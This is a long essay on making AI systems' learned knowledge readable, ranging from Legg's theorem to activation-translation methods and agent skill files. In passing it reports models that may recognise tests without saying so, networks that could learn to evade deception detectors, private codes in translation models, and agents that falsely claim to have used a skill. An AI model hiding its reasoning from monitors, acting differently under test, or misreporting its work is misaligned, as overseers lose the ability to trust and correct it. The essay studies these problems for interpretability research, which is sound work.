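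But a simple design can learn complicated content. An engineer could understand every one of those hundred lines and still not know what the program had learned about hospitals after a year of processing medical records. Salamon and colleagues hoped for a transparent architecture, but that alone would not make the learned content transparent.

In language models, the problem affects more of the system than either chapter from 2002 anticipated. People would at least have understood a seed AI's original design, including the parts that perceived and reasoned. But training a language model produces much of its reasoning as well as its facts, and stores both in the same weights. Developers can document the training program and the code that runs the network, as Voss wanted, and still not know how the model arrives at an answer.

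## Whether learned knowledge can be made readable

Some researchers argue that any system that learns enough about the world will end up with contents people can't read, however simple its design. The most rigorous result supporting this view is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

### A limit on short predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered programs that see the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. In the same way, *K(p)* is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p*. Legg proved that if *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

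*K(p) > n − c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must be roughly a million bits long itself. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor *p*. Write a program that runs *p*, looks at its prediction for the next digit, and prints the opposite digit, again and again.
2. *p* gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
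3. The new program is just *p* with a few lines added, so the complexity of the sequence is at most *K(p) + c*.
4. If *p* learns everything up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. So *K(p) + c* is greater than *n*.

Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than this minimum. It runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the digits so far. It needs one stored number, the count of those programs that print forever, to determine when it can stop waiting for output from the others. That number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and the theorem implies that nobody could compress it much, so its digits would look random. An engineer could understand every line of the code and know what the number stood for, but still learn nothing from its digits.

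The theorem has limited implications for real AI systems. It concerns length, and a long store can consist of readable statements, as an encyclopedia does. Of the four conditions for readability, the theorem bears on how hard a store is to survey, but not on its notation or labels. It also applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A short program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complicated the beginning is.

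The sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. By the hundredth digit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, which probably covers anything people would want to predict. The program is useless in practice, because by then it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. But it shows that a short program can learn about the world if given enough time.

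In the same paper, Legg also proved that beyond some value of *n*, which he put at around 1,000 for reasonable choices, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to *n*. This rules out proving that a program is an extremely general learner, but not narrower proofs, such as those that guaranteed safe AI would need.

### A short learner with complicated contents

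Even a short program can learn a great deal from its data. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) thinks a fairly short program for intelligence may well be possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". He is responding to the hope that someone will write an elegant program that is safe because people understand it. He labels his argument "intuitive speculation".

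Part of his case is an interpretation of Legg's theorem. The code that trains a language model is fairly simple, but people compare an ideal predictor with the trained model, which is extremely complicated and can pick up new patterns from the text in its prompt. Another part of his case is about compression. A learner that stores what it knows in as few bits as possible removes every regularity it can find, leaving no pattern for a reader to notice.

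The point about compression is correct but doesn't establish Wyeth's conclusion. A compressed copy of an encyclopedia looks like noise too, but anyone with the right program can recover the articles. A store also doesn't have to be as small as possible. SNOMED CT contains thousands of redundant definitions, and clinicians still use it. The argument does show that reading a very compact store requires a decoder, and nobody has a complete one for a neural network.

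Steven Byrnes made a simpler argument in a comment on Wyeth's post. He asked whether the elegant program's source code would include the fact that tires are usually black. If it does, it must also include countless other facts, and the code will be very complicated because the world is. If it doesn't, the code must describe an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be simple and clear, but the complicated knowledge it learns would still have to be stored somewhere. The algorithm that trained GPT-3 was also simple and clear, yet Yudkowsky had always considered GPT-3 inscrutable.

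### Mayer and Byrnes on the form of the contents

Johannes Mayer, a researcher who hopes to understand intelligence well enough to program it, accepted that a model of the whole world would be too large to read. He thought engineers could still control its form. Programmers make code easier to follow by avoiding the "goto" command, which makes a program jump from one place to another, and they can enforce that rule without knowing what the program is about. Mayer hoped to find similar rules for learned knowledge. He also suggested that someone who knew how a system stored its concepts could write an algorithm to find the smallest set of them it needed for a task. He thought that for many tasks this set would leave out human psychology, so the system would be unable to reason about manipulating people.

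Byrnes replied that the distinctions that matter for safety don't appear at that level, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating them, or between an ingenious solution and one that cheats on the measure of success. He suggested assuming that the system stores everything in a Bayesian network, or any other known format, and thinking for as long as one likes about what that has to do with safety. He guessed the answer was "very little".

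He also doubted that the smallest set of concepts would exclude knowledge about people. A system designing a better solar cell needs money and laboratories for its experiments, and people control both, so knowing how to manipulate people would be useful. An algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street can learn about pedestrians in the same way.

Mayer gave another example, a program that plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. An engineer who understands the search can limit how many steps ahead it looks, which seems more informative than giving a neural network less computing power. Byrnes objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and that it might take fewer than the plan the engineer wanted.

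Byrnes is right that a format isn't enough by itself. Suppose a system's plan contains the statement "tell the director that the new cell is promising". The same statement could appear in honest advice or in a scheme to get a bigger budget. An engineer who could read the system's other statements could tell which it was by checking whether they include "the new cell is promising" or "the new cell will fail". So readable contents would be worth having, but someone would still have to read them and know what to look for.

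### Training a network to be readable

Instead of deciphering a finished network, developers could train it in a way that favors readable results. One common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*loss = prediction error + λ Σ |aᵢ|*

Here *aᵢ* is the activity of unit *i*, and developers choose *λ* according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up. The penalty pushes most units to zero, which researchers call sparsity, so an engineer has fewer active units to explain at any moment. Researchers can also make the weights sparse, which gives each unit fewer connections to trace.

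John Wentworth argues against this approach in *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?*, a dialogue with two imaginary researchers. One wants to train tree-shaped networks, because decision trees are easy to read. Wentworth answers that the "random forests" of the 2000s already combined many trees, and that people who examined one could often find something that made sense but couldn't read off what its parts represented. The other researcher proposes an elaborate set of sparsity penalties. Wentworth agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, but sees no evidence for the details of the proposal.

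He argues more generally that the world has its own natural divisions, and that guessing them is like drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. A researcher who guesses wrong gets messy results, which show that the guess was wrong but not how to fix it.

A researcher who has published a paper on sparse circuits disagreed in the comments, arguing that rough guesses had produced some results, which they shouldn't have if a guess had to be nearly right before it helped. An earlier method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned list, and those items seem closer to real concepts than single units do. When researchers made the connections sparse as well, they could give simple descriptions of some mechanisms that had previously taken a huge number of tangled items to describe.

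Another commenter's experience supports both sides. The commenter spent months adjusting a DNA language model to make its units easier to interpret, and many of them did match recognizable biological concepts. But the commenter had hoped for one unit for each of two short DNA patterns, CRP and FNR, and instead found a group of units that each responded to a single position in the patterns. Someone who tested only for a "CRP unit" would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about CRP.

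One participant estimated that the method uses computing power 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently than ordinary training. The circuits paper's author thought that was pessimistic, because the team hadn't tried to make the method efficient, but didn't expect it ever to match ordinary training. The author thought a readable model as good as GPT-3 would still teach researchers a lot. That seems right, although it wouldn't help anyone who had to check the much stronger model a company was selling.

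Training can also defeat the tools people use to read a network. If developers penalize a network whenever a detector flags deceptive reasoning, the network might become less deceptive, or it might learn to reason in a form the detector misses, since either change reduces the penalty. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls such training "the most forbidden technique". The post accepts his argument but looks for exceptions, starting from human compassion. People seem to have an innate reward that depends partly on what they believe about a friend, so human brains may already learn from something like a reading of their own thoughts.

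### A world model written like a program

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes to get readable knowledge out of the learning process without making the process itself readable. The result would be a model of the world in a symbolic language, with no goals of its own. People could use it to answer scientific questions. Reading it would be like learning a huge program and a new physics textbook at the same time, which is hard but possible. The plan rests on compression:

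1. Collect a large and varied set of data about the world.
2. Search for the shortest description that reproduces the data exactly.
3. Measure length in a language that people already know, such as Python.
4. A short description avoids repetition, so it will define whatever many parts of the data have in common once and then reuse the definition.
5. If some other language suits the world better, the description can switch to it, but it first has to define that language in Python. The cheapest definition should be a chain of simple steps that a person can follow.

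The third step is meant to exclude neural networks. A program can contain a network, but every weight adds to the program's length, so Ruthenis expects definitions built from simpler parts to be shorter.

Wyeth expects compression to produce noise, while Ruthenis expects it to produce good organization. Both could be partly right. The shortest program for a complicated job would probably reuse its parts well but also be full of tricks that make no sense until someone explains them. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce programs like this, and Ruthenis expects some of this mess. The larger risk is that step 5 fails. If the shortest Python description of what cats look like is longer than a network that recognizes cats, the search will choose the network, with all its weights.

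Ruthenis argues that human understanding shows the plan is possible. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and organisms by breaking them into parts and the parts into smaller parts. He thinks this works because the world is structured that way. However, people do not know how they recognize a face, so human knowledge is only partly an example of what he needs. He replies that a model as understandable to people as their own thoughts would be good enough.

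The plan has three unsolved parts. Ruthenis considers the theory of how to learn a concept from examples well developed. He has ideas about how a system could recognize the same concept in a new setting, but no formal account. He admits in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* that he has hardly started on how to sort raw data into suitable examples. He hoped to finish in three to five years. A commenter who had published on programs that write programs thought the plan needed a revolution in that field and couldn't see what Ruthenis had that its researchers lacked.

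Another commenter doubted that a system without goals could build a good model, because the things to find out are endless. For example, somebody who cared about wrinkled shirts could investigate whether the wrinkles depend on what the sheep ate. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that a good model doesn't need to store every idea in advance, just as people can imagine a triangular light bulb when they need to. Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2002 to show what hand-written concepts lack.

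### Graphs made of vectors

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a compromise between symbols and weights a few years earlier. Each node in a semantic network like Quillian's is a word, but in Drexler's version it is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to use. Links join the vectors into graphs that work a little like sentences. He called these quasilinguistic neural representations. A vector can hold details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact look of a face. A system would write what it learned into a large store of these graphs and look up the relevant ones when needed.

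Drexler cited language models that look up passages of ordinary text as evidence that AI was heading this way. One such model, from DeepMind, had a twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3 but performed about as well. He thought a store of separate entries would be easier to correct than weights, because an engineer could find the entry for a subject and change it. He was more cautious about whether people could read the entries, though he thought some might translate fairly well into English. In the worst plausible case, a reader could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but not what information about stars it contained.

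One critic thought the arrangement would mainly move the problem, because a system that can do everything an unconstrained network could must still contain parts people don't understand. Training would put those parts wherever the designers had not imposed a format, such as in the network that reads and writes the graphs. Drexler replied that the store would complement such networks, not replace them. The networks would handle skills such as conversation, and the store would hold most of the detailed knowledge. This division is reasonable, but an engineer would need to check that the system really used the store, since a network can also memorize facts.

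### Translating a network's activity into English

Researchers can also leave training alone and try to translate the trained network. In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method for translating a network's activations into ordinary English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it processes a particular text. The method doesn't translate the weights. Like MYCIN's answers to WHY, the translations concern one case at a time, and they can't provide a list of everything the model has learned.

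The method works like this:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation at one word, in one layer.
2. Give the activation to a copy of the model called the verbalizer, which writes a few short passages of English about it.
3. Give only the English to another, shortened copy called the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Adjust both copies so that the reproduction gets closer, and repeat with many other texts.

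The idea is that if the numbers survive the trip through English, the English must contain most of the information in them. The score is

*1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)*

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't measure whether the English makes sense, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

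One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the translation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, and ran both versions of the translation through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, and about half the time the model ended the couplet with the new rhyme. Editing a comment in a program doesn't change what the program does, so these translations are closer to the model's workings than a comment is to a program's.

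The method has also helped find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model had inferred from slight hints that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The team recommends reading the translations for themes and not trusting single claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned.

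The computation required limits how much anyone can translate. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for every activation, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain much longer transcripts. Training the two copies for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

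### What a successful reconstruction proves

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), object that the score can't support that description because it shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation. A text can do that without explaining the activation, just as a passport number can identify a person without describing them.

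Šekrst and Geld apply the same objection to the team's evidence that Opus 4.6 can tell when it is being tested. Companies test how models behave in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual. The translations suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognized tests without mentioning it, and such translations tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But it might be a response to stilted prompts or the format of exam questions, which would also become rarer in more realistic tests. It therefore remains open whether the model believes that someone is testing it.

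*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score depends on particular claims. It took a publicly released verbalizer for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time into a false one, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding the important words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to reward getting the gist right. The true share is probably higher than 2%, because in a check the test detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activation.

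Dingeto also built small artificial cases in which he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five runs of ordinary training, the two copies developed private codes: the verbalizer wrote false claims that the reconstructor had learned to decode. When he gave the same text to a reconstructor trained separately, the true claims still helped, but the false ones mostly did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested their own system for hidden codes by shuffling the passages and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. Private codes are a risk of the method, but there is no good evidence of them in the versions people use.

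Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the translations less accurate. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims was high but stayed about the same. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied three families of open models and found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. Chen slowed that increase by estimating the range of activations that would fit a text instead of a single best guess. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to recover the original text from the activation instead of explaining the activation. A separate model then answers questions about the recovered text, which people can inspect.

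A false translation can still be useful if it leads an engineer to the right training data, as in the Russian case. It would be much less useful as evidence that a model had no hidden plans. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this distinction and points out that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation.

### Keeping chosen facts readable

Dingeto's own solution goes back to changing the training of the model. He adds small, simple readers to the network, each of which has to recover some chosen fact from the activations, and trains them together with the network:

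*total loss = language-model loss + w × readers' loss*

In the artificial cases, this made the chosen facts fully recoverable. New verbalizers trained on these networks then stated those facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. The training rewards keeping facts recoverable regardless of their content, so it creates less pressure to hide information than a penalty for bad thoughts would.

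The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. The chosen facts were whether certain words had appeared in the text. With 64 words, a separately trained reader could recover the facts almost perfectly, and the method lowered the probability the model gave to the correct next word by about 1%. With 512 words, it lowered that probability by 13% to 18%. New verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly only about 45% of the time, though they hardly ever did so without the extra training.

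Someone also has to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers during training. This is easy for a fact like "the text contained the word *river*", but doing it for "the system is trying to deceive its user" is close to the original problem of making the system's knowledge readable.

### Having AI write formal proofs

None of these methods has produced a large body of knowledge that people can read and rely on. Another route is to have AI systems write knowledge out in a formal language, and mathematics is the natural place to start. One of its longest proofs is the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians wrote out in about 15,000 pages. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. Suppose a team of AI agents rewrote the whole proof in a form that a computer can check.

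The job would cost $150 million at the price Vulcan paid Cycorp for its chemistry pages. If agents could do the work quickly and cheaply, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that Lenat worried about would largely disappear for mathematics that people have already written down.

People could read the result in one important sense. A formal proof consists of definitions and statements with names, and an engineer can look up any of them and see what it depends on. Most of it doesn't need a human reader, though, because the checker confirms every step. What people need to read is the theorem itself and the definitions it uses. In the notation used for Tux, the theorem looks roughly like this:

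*finite(G) and simple(G) → primeCyclic(G) or alternating(G) or lieType(G) or sporadic(G)*

The first three names on the right stand for infinite families of groups, and the last stands for 26 exceptions. Suppose an agent had defined *sporadic(G)* as "any finite simple group that isn't in the other families". The theorem would then be true and take one line to prove, and the checker would accept it. Only a reader who knew what "sporadic" should mean would notice that the theorem was worthless. The condition about labels applies here too, but in this case a mathematician can check it by reading a small part of the whole.

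Every step of the formal proof can be valid without showing anyone why the theorem is true, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline was correct but left out the reason for it, the drug's effect on teeth. In practice, the human proof was hardly easier to understand, since it was far too long for most mathematicians to read. The formal version also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that human readers had missed.

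The agents' own knowledge would be as hard to read as before, because it is in their weights. That would matter little for the proof, since nobody has to know how an agent found a step, or whether the agent was honest, if the checker accepts the step and people have read the definitions.

### Whether this works outside mathematics

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this for two reasons. First, a proof checker can test each step automatically, so an AI system can keep trying until a step is valid. Second, a mathematical term's definition completely fixes its meaning, so if somebody renamed every symbol in a proof, a mathematician could work out what they stood for, as with the table of sums. The meaning of the symbol "penguin", however, depends on a connection to actual birds, which no proof checker can test.

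AI agents could probably rewrite a medical textbook as rules very quickly, and a reasoner could search the rules for contradictions. But this search would miss some errors. The medical knowledge base SNOMED CT contained the statement that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand, which contradicted nothing, so a person who knew about hands had to find the mistake.

So outside mathematics, most of the work moves from writing to checking. Cyc has about 30 million assertions, and Cycorp's reviewer could check about 20 rules or 600 simple facts an hour. If AI wrote 30 million assertions, checking them would take people about 750 person-years at the rate for rules, or about 25 at the rate for simple facts. Even the higher figure is well below the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc, though it is still a lot of work.

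The prospects are better where a computer can test each statement. Computer programs have exact rules, so a checker can compare them with a specification. Kintsugi could test its rules by playing household games, which are quick to play. But to test a rule about treating pneumonia, doctors need patients and months or years of records, and the records can mislead, as the asthma case showed.

Some knowledge may be impossible to write as statements, or may take millions of lines full of meaningless names, as Byrnes warned. An AI system could also have an excellent store of written knowledge and still act on something different in its weights, so an engineer would have to test whether changing the store changes the system's behavior.

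## Readable notes and instructions in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model. Most of a 2026 agent's knowledge is stored in the model's weights, which are not human-readable, but agents also use ordinary text files containing a project's conventions, procedures for specialist jobs, and notes from earlier sessions.

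A language-model agent's notes and instructions are a knowledge base, and a much easier one to write than Cyc, because the writer needs only English. MYCIN's inference engine applied any rule whose conditions were true, but a language model takes in a rule as text and might not act on it.

### How the files reach the model

A file can affect the model only once its text is in the context window, the text the model is working from at a given moment. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how four harnesses add a file's text to the context window, all in broadly the same way.

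| File | Usual author | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Project instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The project's developers, sometimes with a model's help | In full, at the start of every session |
| Memory notes | The agent | In later sessions, in full or as summaries |
| A skill, which is a folder with a written procedure and sometimes scripts | A specialist or a model | Its name and a short description at the start, and the rest only if the model asks for it |
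| Any other file | Anyone | Only if the agent opens it |

Agents differ in which notes and instructions they load and when, so an engineer who finds a rule in a file can't assume that the model has received it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with one memory file for general facts and another for events. After each reset, the agent gets all the facts back but only a one-line summary of each event. According to *Memorix* (2026), instructions in a subfolder take effect only when the agent works with files in that subfolder.

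### One sentence, from the file to the finished work

The developers of a compiler called OpShin put a warning in their AGENTS.md file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran the agent Claude Code on tasks from this project with and without the file's contents. The warning's path goes like this:

1. A developer writes the warning. An engineer can read it in the file, see from the project's history who added it, and correct it if the tests become faster.
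2. A session starts, and the harness copies the file into the context window. An engineer can check the session's log to confirm that the warning arrived.
3. The model turns the words into numbers and combines them with its weights. An engineer can't follow this step by reading.
4. The model issues a command to run either the whole suite or only the relevant tests. The log records the command.
5. The agent hands in its code, which an engineer can read and test.

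To find out what the warning did at the third step, someone has to change the file and run the agent again. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it had to look up the same text itself. The average attempt took about 34 minutes with either form of access, compared with 45 minutes without the file.

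This is good evidence that a readable sentence changed what an agent did, though it comes from only four or five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern afterward. Another agent, Codex, saved no time. Across the three projects in the study, the file did not measurably affect whether the finished code was correct.

A memory note works the same way, except that the agent writes it. If Claude Code had written the warning itself after one slow run, the note might have recorded a guess. An engineer would have had to find the log of that earlier session to see what the note was based on.

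### Skills from specialists

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 professional tasks. Each combination tried every task three times with skills that specialists had supplied and three times without, and a fixed program marked the results. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

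Much of the gain came from procedures that specialists know and models don't use unprompted. One task was to find which river-monitoring stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the software functions to use, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Skills added an average of 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models already know more of what they need. Specialist knowledge is now the most worth writing down, because language models learn from ordinary text much of the common sense that Lenat wanted people to write down first.

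Longer skills did not bring larger gains, and the average gain on the five tasks with the longest documentation was 0.7 points. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

The average gain is probably larger than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality rating. The skills in their benchmark averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for the roughly two million published skills they counted. Their agents also had a small set of relevant skills for each task, whereas a working agent often has a library of mostly irrelevant ones. Dong and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to measure how much that difference matters, but they were still running it in November 2026.

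It is also uncertain how much of this content people wrote unaided. Li and colleagues screened the task instructions for machine-written text, but that check did not cover the skills.

### Skills from the model itself

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills, then gave each agent's skills to a fresh session of the same agent. All three did worse with these skills than with none.

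| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad writing was only part of the reason. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by Codex and Gemini, and in 10 of them the agent never looked at the skills. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the session writing the skill before it produced an answer.

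When an agent did use its own skill, a mistake in the skill could ruin the result. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model-written skill listed the scan's coordinates as millimeters and included a script to convert them. In two runs, the agent used the script without questioning it, and its answer was off by a factor of about a thousand. The specialist's skill included a warning against assuming millimeters. Anyone who knew the scan's units could have found the mistake by reading one line. But ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the marking to accept the millimeter reading too, which makes this a less clear example of a mistake.

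Models do much better when they can test what they write. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, built a system in which a model drafts a skill, tries the task, and revises the skill if the attempt fails, up to five times. After each failure, another model labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or irrelevant to that run. The labels help the reviser tell a wrong instruction from a correct one that the agent skipped. The table shows how many of 207 tasks each agent solved.

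| Model | No skill | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The first drafts made almost no difference, so nearly all the improvement came after testing. But the last column overstates the method's benefit, because the system could try each task up to six times and stopped at its first success, while the agent without a skill had one try. The system also revised each skill on the same task used to score it, so the results don't measure how well the skills would work on new tasks. The labels themselves seemed to help. On SkillsBench with GPT-5.5, the system repaired 20.8% fewer failures without them.

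*Skill∞* (2026) compares a different automatic method with human-written skills, which Tan and colleagues' main comparison leaves out. On SkillsBench, its agent succeeded 60.7% of the time with automatically improved skills, 56.4% with skills written by specialists, 45.5% with none, and 42.9% with skills that a model had simply written for itself. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), finds that skill libraries that check new entries usually beat those that accept whatever the agent proposes. Kintsugi accepts a new rule only after a test, for the same reason. On this evidence, testing a skill matters more than having a person write it.

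### Instruction files for software projects

More than 60,000 public software projects include a file such as AGENTS.md, and companies that make agents recommend them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent was tested without any file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file.

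With the developers' files, the agents succeeded 2.4 points more often on average than with no file. With the generated files, they succeeded 2 points less often. Either difference could easily be due to chance, though the gap between the two kinds of file was less likely to be (p = 0.038). On another 300 tasks, from projects without developer-written files, generated files lowered success by half a point. The average cost per task on the 138 tasks was:

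| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents cost more to run with a file because they ran more tests and read more of the project. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that an agent could not get from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

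They judged the agents by whether their code passed its tests. Developers also use these files to get code in the style they want, and a file could improve the style without changing the score. Models are also especially good at Python, so instructions might matter more in a less common language.

Khatri's smaller study had a similar result. Claude Code passed 53% of its attempts without the file and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% without it and 57% with it. In the near misses, the agents usually knew enough about the project but made engineering mistakes. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a failure and then retried. No fact about the project would have prevented that. With 17 tasks, though, the study could have missed a sizable benefit. Khatri calculated that it would have detected a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

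The flood skill and the instruction files probably had such different effects because only the skill added much that an agent couldn't find out for itself. An agent can work out most of a project's layout by looking through its files, but it couldn't work out the Geological Survey's method from a table of river levels.

### Whether agents act on what they have read

These files do well on most of the four conditions for readability. They are in plain English, and many are short; the developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' study averaged 641 words. The causation condition is harder to meet. It requires that the statements people read are the ones that produce the behavior.

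Specific instructions often change what agents do. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a project's instruction file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of that gap may arise because developers mostly mention tools that their project uses. But agents also used uv and the projects' own tools more with the file than without it.

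General advice often has little effect on how well an agent performs. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by saving their experience as text, both as full records of earlier attempts and as short lessons that a model has drawn from them. Success usually fell sharply when the researchers emptied the records or swapped in unrelated ones, but it usually hardly changed when they garbled the lessons.

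One of the agents had only the lessons to work from. Removing the whole section of lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but when the researchers kept the heading and replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols, the agent did about as well as with the real ones. An engineer who corrected a false lesson in such a system might therefore see no change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide an action, that models give more weight to their immediate context, and that for some tasks the models already have enough knowledge without the lessons.

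An agent's account of which files it used is unreliable. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 300 logic problems, with and without a skill, and asked after each answer whether the skill had played a part. The models claimed to have used it in 95% of the runs analyzed for this question. The answer differed from the one without the skill in about 34% of all the analyzed runs and in 32% of those where the model claimed to have used the skill, so the claim gave no useful information about whether the skill had changed the answer. Agents in teams that had no skills still named a skill or its supposed source almost every time.

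An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the skill, because it might have reached the same answer by a different route. The problems were also much simpler than an agent's usual work. Even so, the experiment shows why removing or changing a file is a better way to find out what it does than asking the agent.

Hu and colleagues also swapped the skills' names, much as Yudkowsky's test replaces labels with random strings. GPT-5.4 Mini solved 29% of the logic problems without a skill and 81% with the correct one. It solved 79% when the correct procedure appeared under another skill's name, but 28% when a different procedure appeared under the correct name. The improvement came from the procedure rather than the name, so checking only that an agent loaded a skill with the right name does not establish that it has the right procedure.

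Agents can also load the right file and then decide not to follow it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a skill included an instruction to give a total in US dollars. All the orders were in euros, so the agent decided it didn't need to convert anything and failed the task. The agent had written down its reason, so the reviser could fix the instruction by adding that it applied even when every order was in the same currency. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

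Other failures happen earlier. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), which draws on 8,135 trial records, finds that agents sometimes choose a skill meant for a different situation or apply the right one only superficially. An engineer therefore has to check whether the file reached the model, whether it suited the task, and whether the agent followed it.

### Keeping track of who checked what

Files also go out of date, and a model that follows a wrong instruction can do more harm than one that ignores it. Several designs from 2026 record where each piece of knowledge came from and who approved it.

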